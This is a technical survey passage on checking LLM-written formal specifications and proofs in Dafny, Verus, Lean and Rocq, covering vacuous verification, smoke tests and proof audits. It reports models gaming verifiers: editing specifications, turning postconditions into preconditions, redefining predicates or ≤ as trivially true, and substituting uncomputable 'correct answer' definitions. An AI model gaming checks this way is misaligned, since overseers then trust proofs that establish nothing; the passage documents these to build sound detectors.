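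Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs. They inspected some of the surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code. The inspection was necessary because a mutant can survive even when the specification is not weak. For example, changing `a[i] > m` to `a[i] >= m` in `highest` does not change the result, so this mutant passes even the full specification.

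*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a way to rule out such cases. The tool searches for a mutant M′ that verifies, and for a permitted input x₀ on which M′ and the original program M give different outputs. For the mutant that starts at 0, the readings −5, −3 and −8 would be such an input. Since both programs meet the specification, it must allow two different outputs for x₀. This doesn't always mean that the specification is wrong, because several outputs can be right if, for example, people asked for any position at which a value occurs.

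A mutant's failure to verify does not always show that the specification rules out its behaviour. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier benchmark that scores a specification by the share of mutants that fail verification. For 55 specifications, only 27% of the failures occurred because the postcondition ruled out the mutant's behaviour. Timeouts accounted for 32%, and the rest were other verification failures in the changed code. Mutation testing is also nearly useless for detecting a misled specification, one that describes the program's bug as correct behaviour, because it rejects most mutants of the faulty program for no longer having exactly the same bug.

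### Tests that the verifier checks

The tests in Verus-SpecGym try one output at a time. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, used a stronger kind. Their 110 Dafny programs include test code that calls a function and then asserts something about the result. Dafny has to prove the assertion from the function's specification alone, ignoring its body. After a call to `highest` with 3, 7 and 5, the assertion that the result is 7 requires

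for every y, if the postcondition accepts y, then y = 7.

One such assertion covers every wrong output for that input. If the postcondition omits the membership requirement, 8 and 9 are still possible results and the proof fails, so nobody has to think of 9 in advance.

Catching mistakes in the other direction requires negative assertions, which are statements that Dafny should fail to prove. In one of the programs, a search function may return any position at which a value occurs. The value 3 is at positions 0 and 3 of the test array, so Dafny should be unable to prove that the result is 0. If it can, the postcondition is too strict. Similarly, if a function requires a sorted array, Dafny should reject a call with an unsorted one.

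With feedback from Dafny, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that verified for 108 of the 110 programs. Faria and colleagues compared all 110 specifications with expert-written ones and found 106 equivalent. Of the other four, three had preconditions that were too permissive and one had a postcondition that was too strict. None of these mistakes is dangerous, as one would expect, because the ordinary assertions had already filtered out weak postconditions. Negative assertions detected all four mistakes, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected them.

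These results are much better than those in Verus-SpecGym, but the task was easier because the programs were small and correct, and the models could see the test assertions while they worked. The method also depends on what Dafny can prove. Dafny may fail to prove a true assertion without extra hints, which makes a good specification look weak. It may also fail to prove a negative assertion only because the proof is hard, and a postcondition that is too strict then goes unnoticed.

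Spec-Harness reduces this problem by counting a case only if the specification is proved to accept or reject it. It replaces the body of a Java method with a fixed input and output, and the verifier OpenJML then tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects the pair. Each specification gets a separate score for each of the four tests. The wrong outputs are small changes to the right one. For a right output of 7, they would typically be 5, 6, 8, 9 and 0. The postcondition without the membership requirement rejects 5, 6 and 0, so it would score 0.6 on this input.

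Separate scores for preconditions and postconditions show what to repair. For example, one method swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A model's postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so "a" could become "Q". Its precondition also excluded valid characters such as "+". The postcondition needed to be stricter and the precondition more permissive, but a single mutation score of 0.36 could not show this. Removing the precondition raised the score only to 0.39.

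Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that OpenJML had already verified, most of them written by language models. Only 40.1% rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong outputs, and 35.6% also accepted at least three-quarters of the right ones. These figures are low partly because about a quarter of the specifications scored zero for having no postcondition or coming with altered code.

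Houdini had the highest verification rate but did worst on these scores. For loop invariants, it checks that candidates hold when the loop starts, which removes contradictions. It has no such check for candidate preconditions, so it kept contradictory ones, and in 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

The scores can also guide a model while it writes. When Codex could see them, the share of its specifications that verified and reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores rose from 60% to 75% on one set of 120 tasks and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code's share rose from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%. Misu and colleagues measured these results on tests the agents had not seen. Claude Code also verified fewer programs, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove.

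Spec-Harness gets its expected outputs by running a reference implementation, which it assumes is correct. If that implementation has a bug, a specification that describes the buggy behavior can get perfect scores.

### Proving that two specifications agree

If an expert has already written a specification, a tool could try to prove that the model's version is equivalent to it:

for all x and y, S₁(x, y) ⇔ S₂(x, y).

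A successful proof would settle the question for all inputs if the expert's version is right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, argue that a failed proof means very little, because the specifications may differ or the proof may be too hard to find.

Yang and colleagues wrote reference specifications for 164 short programming problems in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. For 29 problems, both the reference and a model's specification had passed tests. A model then searched for proofs that the two specifications were equivalent and found them for 9 of the 29 pairs. For 3 more, it proved that one specification implies the other but failed to prove the reverse. Yang and colleagues inspected these three pairs and concluded that they were also equivalent. The other 17 remain undecided. A benchmark that treated every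 failed proof as a wrong specification would give a success rate of 31% and wrongly reject at least three specifications.

It is sometimes easy to show that two specifications differ, because one pair (x, y) that the first accepts and the second rejects is enough. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer to test specifications on individual cases. A model has to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts each correct output. It also tries to prove that the specification accepts one of ten wrong outputs produced by mutated programs.

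Even these smaller proofs were often too hard for the prover. The models' specifications passed for between 1.22% and 28.05% of the problems, but the experts' specifications passed for only 30.5%. The scores therefore partly measure the prover's ability, and 28.05% should not be read as the share of specifications that were faithful.

No specification that passed the acceptance tests failed a wrong-output test. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the problems being simple and the tests varied. But their wrong-output check misses a permissive specification whenever the model fails to prove that the specification accepts the wrong output. In Verus-SpecGym, where the computer can usually run the specification, wrong outputs and invalid inputs exposed many more errors.

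### What passing the tests leaves open

A failed test shows that the specification is wrong, provided the test's expected answer is right and the tool actually evaluated the specification. Passing tests can't show that a specification is right, because for any finite set of tests someone could write a wrong specification that passes them all. Suppose a postcondition for `highest` requires the result to be one of the readings only if there are at most three of them. It passes every test with up to three readings, but for four or more it accepts any number at least as high as every reading, even one that isn't among them.

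Random tests can support a statistical claim about how often a specification is wrong. If it gives the wrong verdict on a fraction p of cases, the chance that k independent tests all miss the problem is (1 − p)^k. With p = 3% and k = 100, this is about 5%. A hundred passes are therefore good evidence that the specification is wrong on fewer than about 3% of such cases, but attackers look for the cases it gets wrong.

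The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive. The scores in Verus-SpecGym levelled off because further tests from Codeforces mostly repeated failures that earlier ones had found. This levelling off doesn't show that the surviving specifications are faithful. If all the test readings for `highest` come from summer days, the precondition that every reading must be at least 0 will pass every test, even a million of them.

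## Verification that succeeds without establishing anything

Even a wrong specification usually rules out some programs. If a specification rules out none, a correct verifier approves whatever code comes with it, because a claim that requires nothing is true. The function `highest` could end up with such a vacuous proof in four ways:

- *No postcondition.* If a model deletes both `ensures` lines, the verifier can still prove that the loop ends, but a function that always returns 0 passes too.
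- *A postcondition that any result satisfies.* The last `ensures` line requires some k with `0 <= k < n && a[k] == \result`. If a model writes `==>` instead of `&&`, every result satisfies the line. With k = −1, the part before the arrow is false, which makes the whole implication true.
- *Contradictory preconditions.* If the precondition requires both n ≥ 1 and n < 1, it allows no calls, so the function may return anything.
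- *Code that no allowed input reaches.* Suppose the function starts with `if (n == 0) return 500;`. The precondition n ≥ 1 excludes this case, so the verifier accepts any number there. If a real caller passes an empty list, the device reports 500 degrees.

### Why a contradiction proves everything

The function below returns its input, but its postcondition claims that the result is always 42.

```c
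/*@ requires x > 5;
    requires x < 3;
    ensures  \result == 42;
*/
int f(int x) { return x; }
```

The verifier has to prove this formula for every x:

x > 5 ∧ x < 3 ⇒ x = 42

A counterexample would need to make the left side true and the right side false. No number is both above 5 and below 3, so no counterexample exists and the formula is true. This argument doesn't use the right side, so the left side would also imply x = 43 or even 0 = 1.

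*No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) gives Frama-C almost the same function, with x < 0 and x > 0 as its preconditions. Frama-C proved all three goals. A caller would expose the mistake, because Frama-C checks the preconditions at each call and no value of x satisfies both. But the function at the top of a program has no caller in the analysed code.

Contradictions are harder to spot when only some calls trigger them. In an example from the Dafny team (2023), the function `Find` has a contract but no code yet. Its postcondition requires the returned position to lie strictly between `start` and `end`. This is possible for 0 and 5, but one caller passes 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. After that call, Dafny can prove anything, including that a search for 43 found the value 42.

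### What four kinds of detector can find

| Problem | Ask for an example | Try to prove something false | See what the proof used | Look for the intended specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | Yes | No | Yes, as unused code | Yes |
| Postcondition always true | Yes | No | Yes, as unused code | Only if it doesn't mention that specification |
| Contradictory preconditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
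| Contradiction after a call | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreachable code | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A "yes" means that the detector can find the problem, not that it always will.

### Asking for an example

The simplest detector uses the solver to look for one input that satisfies the precondition. For `highest`, a list with a single reading of 20 is enough. For `f`, the solver can prove that no such input exists. Certora, which makes a verifier for smart contracts, describes such a check in *Rule Sanity Checks*. The check would flag, for example, a rule that requires x to be both above 2 and below 1.

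A similar question detects empty postconditions: is there any output that the postcondition rejects? Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, put both questions to Verus as proof obligations, where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition:

- P ≡ false
- Q ≡ true

If Verus proves either obligation, the contract is trivial, but if it proves neither, the contract may still be trivial. The second obligation does not assume the precondition P, so a contradictory P cannot make a good postcondition appear trivial.

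Verus had accepted 7,081 programs with contracts written by language models. Only 104 of the contracts (1.5%) were trivial, nearly all because the postcondition was always true.

How often the model wrote empty postconditions, which are always true, depended heavily on the system that prompted it. With GPT-4o, 12.6% of the contracts from AutoVerus had one, compared with 0.4% from StarVerus. Verus still accepted more of the AutoVerus programs (77.0% against 73.4%). AutoVerus was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its developers built it to prove contracts that people supply, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues adapted it to write its own.

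Trivial contracts were much rarer than doubtful ones. Of the 7,081 contracts, 42.3% passed all three of the study's checks, which also included test cases and a comparison with a reference contract. The rest were not necessarily all wrong, since for 55% of the flagged contracts the only evidence was a failed attempt to prove that they matched the reference. Some references were trivial too, and 17 of the trivial contracts matched one of these.

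Asking for examples misses any specification that is only partly empty. If a model makes the `==>` mistake in `highest` but keeps the other `ensures` line, the postcondition still rejects results that are too low, so it passes this check. The contract of `Find` also passes, because the contradiction arises only for certain calls.

### Trying to prove something false

Frama-C's smoke tests check for contradictions throughout the code. With the option `-wp-smoke-tests`, the WP plug-in inserts `check \false` at selected points and tries to prove it. The proof can succeed only if the assumptions contradict each other or no permitted run reaches that point, so a successful proof indicates a problem.

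WP uses `check` rather than `assert` because it would add an asserted false to its assumptions, and everything later in the function would then follow. It places tests at the start of each function and loop, after calls and in each branch, but it skips most statements in a straight sequence, since a run that reaches the first also reaches the others. In `highest`, WP would prove the `check` inside the `n == 0` branch, revealing that the code there is unreachable. Developers who want to keep such code as a safeguard can mark it with `assert \false`, which silences the warning.

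The technology company Thales used smoke tests while verifying a JavaCard virtual machine, which has over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of annotations. Blanchard and colleagues report that 37 of the 2,350 tests revealed unreachable code, all of it because of deliberate limits on the version they analyzed. The tests added about 20 minutes to a proof that took over four hours. In other work, smoke tests have revealed errors in WP itself, especially in its library of axioms.

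A smoke test passes if the solver runs out of time, whereas a timeout in ordinary verification leaves the program unapproved. On the virtual machine, the solver found six of the unreachable points with two seconds per test but only one of them with one second. It found no more with ten seconds. Smoke tests also cannot detect an empty postcondition. `highest` still passes them all when its `ensures` lines are removed, because every line of its code is reachable.

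For each test case in Spec-Harness, Misu and colleagues try to prove both a claim and its opposite. Both proofs can succeed only if the solver's assumptions contradict each other, so the paired attempts also guard against contradictory contracts for helper functions.

### Seeing what the proof used

To prove the postcondition of `f`, a verifier gives the solver the assumptions together with the opposite of the claim:

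| Statement | Where it comes from | Needed for the contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| x > 5 | Precondition | Yes |
| x < 3 | Precondition | Yes |
| result = x | Function body | No |
| result ≠ 42 | Opposite of the postcondition | No |

The solver reports that the four statements cannot all be true, which completes the proof. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that is contradictory on its own. Here the core consists of the two preconditions. It does not include the negated postcondition, so the same proof would work for any postcondition.

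Dafny has offered this check since version 4.4, through the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`. A second option, `--warn-redundant-assumptions`, reports assumptions that no proof used. Dafny can also list code that no proof used, which helps reveal a missing postcondition. In the Dafny team's example, a binary search has no postcondition, so Dafny proves only that it never reads outside the array. The `return` statements appear in the list because they could return anything. Users have to request this list and read it themselves, since people often leave parts of a program unspecified on purpose.

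In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) ran static coverage analysis on four Dafny projects with about 22,800 proof goals. It produced 707 warnings, 537 of them about assumptions or assertions that no proof needed. Another 69 came from a contradiction in the axioms that Dafny adds to programs, which Dafny's developers have since fixed. Some warnings concerned intentional proofs by contradiction, which users can mark as such.

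The analysis raised the average time per solver query by 20% to 73%, depending on the project, but changed the median by only −4% to 6%, so a few hard proofs accounted for most of the increase. Some proofs also stopped working, and failures on the largest project rose from 3 to 15. Smoke tests on that project took longer and produced 2,897 warnings, up from 78.

A warning about contradictory assumptions is reliable, because the statements in the core contradict each other without the claim. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because solvers do not always return the smallest core. For `f`, a solver could return all four statements, which would make the postcondition appear necessary for the contradiction.

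In Verus, a similar check was still a proposal in May 2026. The option, `-V check-vacuity`, would repeat each successful proof with labelled assumptions and inspect the unsat core. Without it, users can still write the check as an ordinary proof obligation, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues did.

### Looking for the intended specification

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, propose a test for systems that keep the specification in a separate file. Let Preds(S) be the names of the predicates and functions defined in that file, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in the i-th line of the postcondition. The test requires that, for at least one line,

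Preds(S) ∩ Ids(Eᵢ) ≠ ∅.

This takes less than 10 milliseconds and needs no solver, but it looks only at names. Suppose the specification file for `highest` defines a predicate `IsHighest`:

| Postcondition | Link test | Says something useful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejects | No |
| The two original `ensures` lines, written out in full | Rejects | Yes |
| `IsHighest(a, r)`, defined correctly | Accepts | Yes |
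| `IsHighest(a, r)`, defined as `true` | Accepts | No |

Vempaty and colleagues applied the test to their reproduction of an earlier system, in which a model writes a Dafny program that Dafny checks and translates into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and three sets of programming tasks. The last two columns are shares of the accepted samples.

| Tasks | Samples | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Passed the link test |
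|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

Dafny can therefore accept 99.1% of programs while proving almost nothing about their results. But the figures do not measure how often a model writes an empty specification when asked for a real one, because the reproduced system never asked for postconditions. The example in its prompt has none and lists expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs.

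92.6% of the HumanEval samples passed the basic tests, so the figures don't show that the code was bad either. The 3.4% of accepted HumanEval samples that had a postcondition but failed the link test may include some with meaningful conditions written out in full.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which translates Dafny into Rust and enforces the link test on every component. On one set of tasks, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified samples (11.48%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. These failures could come from specifications with the wrong content, or from errors in the translation to Rust, the test setup or the expected answers. Vempaty and colleagues did not separate these causes.

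Samples that passed the hidden tests did not always have correct specifications either. Of the 1,316 verified samples in the second set that passed these tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed the checks from *VeriContest* (2026), which compare the precondition with a reference and run the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

### Negative controls

A smoke test is a simple negative control that uses a false claim instead of a faulty program. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses more elaborate negative controls in verifying that circuits do not leak secrets. The standard method compares two copies of a circuit that receive the same public inputs but hold different secrets. The solver has to prove that O⁽⁰⁾ = O⁽¹⁾ at all times, where O⁽⁰⁾ and O⁽¹⁾ are what an outsider can observe from each copy.

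Such proofs can take hours, so a language model suggests ways to simplify them. One is to replace a complicated part of the circuit with a short law. For example, a multiplier may split each number into random-looking pieces to protect it, while the proof needs only the law that the recombined output equals a · b. SLED-IFV accepts this simplification only if four checks give the right results:

| Claim | Required result |
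|---|---|
| The real multiplier obeys the law | Proof |
| The real multiplier obeys a deliberately false law | Counterexample |
| The circuit keeps its secret when the law replaces the multiplier | Proof |
| A deliberately leaky circuit keeps its secret | Counterexample |

If the setup for the multiplier accidentally requires a signal to be 0 and 1 at once, the solver could prove both the true law and the false one. The lack of a counterexample to the false law would reveal the mistake. The leaky circuit checks the main proof in the same way. The model can also suggest facts that link the two copies, such as equal counters. The solver has to prove these facts together with the main property, with only the leaky circuit as a control.

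Both controls are stricter than smoke tests because they require an actual counterexample, so the proof does not count if the solver runs out of time. In all nine test cases, SLED-IFV found a simplification that passed, and every control produced its counterexample. Two of the proofs had not finished in 12 hours without simplification, but took under a minute each with it.

The main weakness is that the same model writes the simplification and the controls. A separate program restricts what the model may edit, and rejects new assumptions and changes to the property. But a control can obey these rules and still be too easy. Suppose the setup for the multiplier accidentally fixes b at 0, and the program overlooks this. The false law that the output is a · b + 1 still gives a counterexample, because the output is 0 instead of 1. The false law that the output is a · b + b would give none, and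 that would expose the restriction. But a model that has not noticed the restriction has no particular reason to choose the second law.

Similarly, a circuit that copies its secret straight to the output shows only that the setup can detect an obvious leak. Dai and colleagues do not report how many faulty setups the controls caught, so the nine successes do not give a detection rate.

Controls from another source reduce the risk that one misunderstanding affects both the proof and its test. In the experiments by Faria and colleagues, for example, the negative assertions came with the programs, so the model did not write them. Smoke tests leave the model nothing to choose, since they always check whether false can be proved. But they would not detect that b is fixed at 0, because the multiplier can still run and false remains impossible to prove.

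## What an accepted proof rests on: statement, axioms and unproved steps

Dafny and Frama-C search for most of a proof, with hints from a person or a model. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the person or model supplies the whole proof and the software checks it. Models now write such proofs so long that few people want to read them. Readers can still find out what a proof establishes and what it assumes without following every step.

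### What the kernel checks

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so it checks a proof by checking the expression's type, much as a compiler checks that a function receives a number and not text. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The theorem below states that the counter in the doubling loop grows whenever it is at least 1.

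```lean
theorem grows (c : Nat) (h : 1 ≤ c) : c < c * 2 := by
  omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. `omega` calls a tactic, a program that searches for a proof and produces an expression. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, works out the type of that expression and compares it with the statement. Later proofs can use `grows` like any other function. If p is a proof of 1 ≤ 5, then `grows 5 p` is a proof of 5 < 5 · 2. If p is only a proof of 0 ≤ 5, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the expression.

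A bug in `omega`, like a bug in the solver behind a loop-bound certificate, cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem unless the kernel also has an error.

This guarantee covers the exact statement, under the current definitions. Suppose temperature readings are natural numbers, and a model has to state that two successive readings a and b never differ by more than 10 degrees. It writes `(a - b) ^ 2 ≤ 100`, which would be right for integers. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 20 − 90 is 0, and a jump from 20 to 90 degrees satisfies the formula. The kernel would accept a valid proof of this formula, even though the formula is much weaker than the intended property.

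The guarantee also depends on axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Lean normally uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and one treats equivalent objects as one object. If a model adds an axiom that contradicts these, it could prove anything.

Lean accepts a file with missing proofs. The placeholder `sorry` stands for a proof that someone still has to write, and Lean gives a warning rather than an error so that people can work on unfinished files. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes compiling a file from verifying a proof.

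### Five checks

An audit closes these gaps in five steps:

1. *Compare the statement with a trusted copy.* This detects a proof of something else, such as a theorem with a weaker conclusion or an extra condition.
2. *List every axiom the proof uses, directly or through other theorems.* Lean does this with the command `#print axioms` and Rocq with `Print Assumptions`. The list exposes an unproved claim even if it sits deep in a chain of lemmas.
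3. *Look for steps that the author declared instead of proving.* In Lean, `sorry` appears in the list of axioms. Verus has several markers that tell it to trust a claim, and a checker can search the code for them.
4. *Check that no definition has changed.* If a statement says `IsHighest(a, r)` and the model's file redefines `IsHighest` as `true`, the statement looks the same but requires nothing.
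5. *Rebuild everything in a clean environment.* This detects results that depend on leftover files or altered libraries, or on declarations that never went through the kernel.

The comparison comes first because a spotless list of axioms is worth little if the proof is of the wrong theorem.

### How the checkers of 2026 carry out the audit

AXLE is a cloud service from the company Axiom Math that checks Lean proofs at scale. Xin and colleagues compare it with two stricter tools, SafeVerify and Comparator. Comparator comes from the organisation that develops Lean. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the grader for a benchmark in which models write and verify whole Lean projects. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues had models prove properties of distributed systems in Verus. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) presents VeruSyn,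 which produced 6.9 million verified Verus programs as training data. In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge built a similar audit into their experiments with Rocq.

| Checker | Statement | Unproved steps | Definitions and rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Compares it with a trusted version | Rejects unproved claims | Re-checks every declaration in a sandbox |
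| AXLE | Compares it with a trusted version | Allows only the three standard axioms | Isolates each request but does not re-check declarations |
| Vero's grader | Inserts the model's answers into a fresh copy of the task | Allows the standard axioms and any that the benchmark's curators approve | Restores the original definitions and screens new ones |
| TLA-Verus | Compares everything except proof code with the task | Rejects added trust markers | Allows new definitions but no changes or deletions |
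| VeruSyn | Compares a fingerprint of each function's specification | Rejects added trust markers | Requires proof that every loop ends |
| Viennot and colleagues | Requires the text up to the proof to stay the same | Rejects axioms and partial proofs | Forbids new imports and recompiles in a clean directory |

Vero's grader copies only the text between certain markers into an untouched copy of the project, which discards any change the model made outside them. It therefore doesn't have to judge whether the model's version of a statement is equivalent to the original. RAINFALL also guards against such changes, but it does so by comparing program structure, so it has to detect them.

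Checkers that compare statements differ in how literally they do it. Comparator and SafeVerify do not simplify expressions before comparing them, so they can reject a harmless rewording, such as 4 ≤ n in place of 2 + 2 ≤ n. AXLE has an option for a more lenient comparison.

A Verus task may already contain trust markers for good reasons, for example where the code relies on hardware or an outside library. A checker that rejected every marker would reject every answer to such a task. TLA-Verus and VeruSyn therefore count only the markers that the model's answer adds. This rule doesn't catch a false assumption in the original task, which can still support a false result.

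*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports that small fine-tuned models are especially prone to these shortcuts. The most common is changing the specification. In one example, the model turned a function's postconditions into preconditions, so the properties it was supposed to prove became assumptions. If such answers stay in the training data, the next model learns to produce more of them.

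Viennot and colleagues forbid new imports because an imported file can redefine a term in the statement. Some standard arithmetic tactics need an extra import, so the audit could initially reject valid proofs that used them. When the server loaded these tactics in advance, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 99 successes and lost 5 in 488 attempts on competition problems, though some of the gain may come simply from having the tactics available.

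### Definitions that an axiom list does not reveal

A proof can be worthless even when its statement is unchanged and its list of axioms is clean. Many types in Lean get the meaning of a symbol such as ≤ from a separate declaration, and a model may be free to add one. If the model's version of ≤ makes every comparison true, any theorem about sorted data becomes trivial. The list of axioms stays clean because the model has proved the theorem, but with the wrong meaning of ≤.

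Vero's grader therefore screens the declarations that a model adds. Fixed rules flag a declaration that ignores its inputs or takes priority over one from the standard library. The grader rejects a declaration that does both. If it does only one, a language model reads the surrounding code and decides whether to reject it. This is the only step in the grader that is not deterministic.

Ye and colleagues found a subtler case while developing the benchmark. The task was to write a program that finds the shortest path through a network and to prove that its answers are optimal. The submission defined its function as "the correct answer, if there is one", without a way to compute it, which made the function easy to prove correct. The program actually ran a separate, ordinary algorithm that the proofs did not cover. That algorithm may well have been right. Its results matched those of the reference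 program on 20,440 generated networks, so testing would not have exposed the problem.

A function defined as "the correct answer" meets any specification that has exactly one correct answer, so stronger specifications would not have helped. The grader now rejects this kind of substitution in the files where models write their programs. If it finds one, it marks every specification in that run as failed.

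### What AXLE leaves out for speed

Training a model to prove theorems can require thousands of checks at once, so AXLE skips the most computationally intensive part of the audit. It relies on every declaration in Lean's memory having gone through the kernel in the normal way. Lean lets programs modify that memory directly, so someone could deliberately write a file that bypasses the kernel. Comparator and SafeVerify guard against this by sending each declaration through the kernel again.

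Xin and colleagues ran all three tools on 1,000 requests that AXLE had received from its users, with a limit of ten minutes per request.

| Checker | Median time | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 seconds | 1,000 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 999 |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 938 |

AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which both gave a verdict. AXLE and SafeVerify disagreed on 7 of 999. In all 7, SafeVerify rejected a proof because Lean had given the proof's private helper lemmas different internal names in the two files. The theorem itself matched, so these were false rejections.

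The agreement is limited evidence that AXLE can safely skip checks. Both AXLE and Comparator rejected 880 of the 938 requests, and skipping a check cannot cause a false acceptance among proofs that AXLE rejects anyway. Only the 58 proofs that AXLE accepted are evidence about the checks it skips. If 5% of its acceptances were wrong in a way that Comparator detects, a sample of 58 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no such errors. The requests also came from ordinary users, who had little reason to attack the checker. Xin and colleagues recommend the slower tools for proofs from untrusted sources.

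### How often an audit overturns an accepted proof

The 880 rejections in that comparison include proofs that failed to compile, so they don't measure how often an audit catches something that compilation misses. Two other experiments give better figures.

In Vero, four model configurations attempted 2,705 specifications in each of two modes. In one mode, the model had to write both the program and the proof, and in the other it had to prove an existing program correct. The axiom check rejected 368 results, and 14,157 passed the whole audit, so the check rejected about 2.5% of the proofs that would otherwise have counted.

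Most of these proofs were not wrong. They typically used a tactic that proves a claim by running compiled code, which is faster but requires trusting Lean's compiler as well. GPT-5.5 used it to show that converting each of 58 numbers to a character and back returns the original number. The claim is true and the tactic is a normal part of Lean, but the kernel never verified the calculation. On that project, the check rejected 28 of the model's 53 results. A user who trusts the compiler might reasonably accept the rejected results.

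Strelbytska and colleagues measured a more serious failure, in which a model passes Verus by editing the code or specification. They gave eleven models 150 small Verus functions to prove, with three attempts each. Across all models, there were 1,065 failed attempts on tasks that the given model never solved. In 5% of these, Verus accepted the proof but an audit rejected it because of such an edit. Without the audit, these attempts would have counted as successes. They make up at least 1.5% of all the attempts that Verus accepted.

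The share was 27% of failed attempts for GPT-5.6-terra and 2% for gpt-oss-120b. But 69% of the weaker model's failures were syntax errors, and it rarely got far enough for Verus to accept anything, so its lower share doesn't show that it was more careful.

Strelbytska and colleagues translated 40 longer tasks in two ways, and on these the shares were 1% of 474 failed attempts and 0% of 450. The model returned only the body of the proof, which the researchers' software attached to the original file. The tasks also differed in other ways, but a model that cannot submit a new specification has far fewer chances to change it.

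### When a model also wrote the statement

Every check so far needs a trusted statement. If a model has translated a theorem from ordinary mathematics or a requirement from English, the only formal statement is the one the model wrote. The audit can show that the proof establishes this statement, but somebody has to judge whether the statement matches the original theorem or requirement.

For some theorems this is easy. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills more than a hundred pages, but in Lean the statement takes only a few lines:

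```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : Nat) (hn : 3 ≤ n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A reader with school mathematics can compare this statement with the familiar version, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The statement uses only natural numbers, addition, powers and comparisons, all with their standard definitions. If a formal proof of it passes the five checks, readers can know what the proof establishes without reading it.

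Even here, omitting the condition that a is positive would make the statement false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the proof attempt would fail. Adding a condition such as n ≤ 4 would be more dangerous, because the theorem would still be true but would cover only two exponents, which Fermat and Euler settled centuries ago.

Statements about software are usually harder to read. One theorem in Vero is about a digital piggy bank on a blockchain. The theorem is that in every state the blockchain can reach, if the piggy bank has no payments pending, its recorded balance equals the money in its account. To judge the formal version, a reader must also check how the project defines a blockchain state, a reachable state and a pending payment.

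Mistranslations of this kind are common. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used models to translate thousands of program specifications between Lean, Dafny and Verus, or into one of them from Python and English. Other models then wrote programs and proofs. They inspected five random successes for each language and source, about 120 in total. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The researchers found no problems in Dafny but many in Verus, mostly from translation. Some of the Lean specifications were already weak in the original source.

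Roughly a quarter of these accepted proofs established something other than what people had intended, about ten times the share that Vero's axiom check rejected. That ratio is only rough, because the two experiments used different models and tasks and the sample was small. Counting only successful proofs probably raises the share, since a weak specification is easier to prove, but successful proofs are also the ones a user receives.

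### Finding a wrong statement without a trusted copy

If a mistranslated statement is false, a model can sometimes prove that it is. AXLE includes a tool that looks for a counterexample or a proof of the opposite. Vero lets models submit such proofs as evidence against the benchmark itself. When a model has to write the program, for instance, it can show that a specification S is impossible to meet:

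¬∃ impl, S(impl)

Here impl stands for any implementation of the functions in the project. A model can also prove that several individually satisfiable specifications contradict each other, or that the reference program violates its specification. During the benchmark's development, such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But they can only expose statements that are too strong. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem with n ≤ 4 is true, so no such proof exists for it.

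Comparing two translations can expose errors in either one. Strelbytska and colleagues translated descriptions of distributed systems from the modelling language TLA+ into Verus twice, once with a rule-based program and once with a language model. When they compared the two versions of candidate tasks, they found a pair that contradicted each other about the same system. Such a difference shows that something is wrong, but someone has to check the original to find out which version to correct.

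Translations that Verus accepts with an empty proof are also worth checking. Among the statements that the language model translated and judged provable, Verus accepted 1,235 of 13,608 (9%) this way. The figure for the rule-based translator was 145 of 6,070 (2%). These percentages are not error rates, because some of the properties may be easy to prove.

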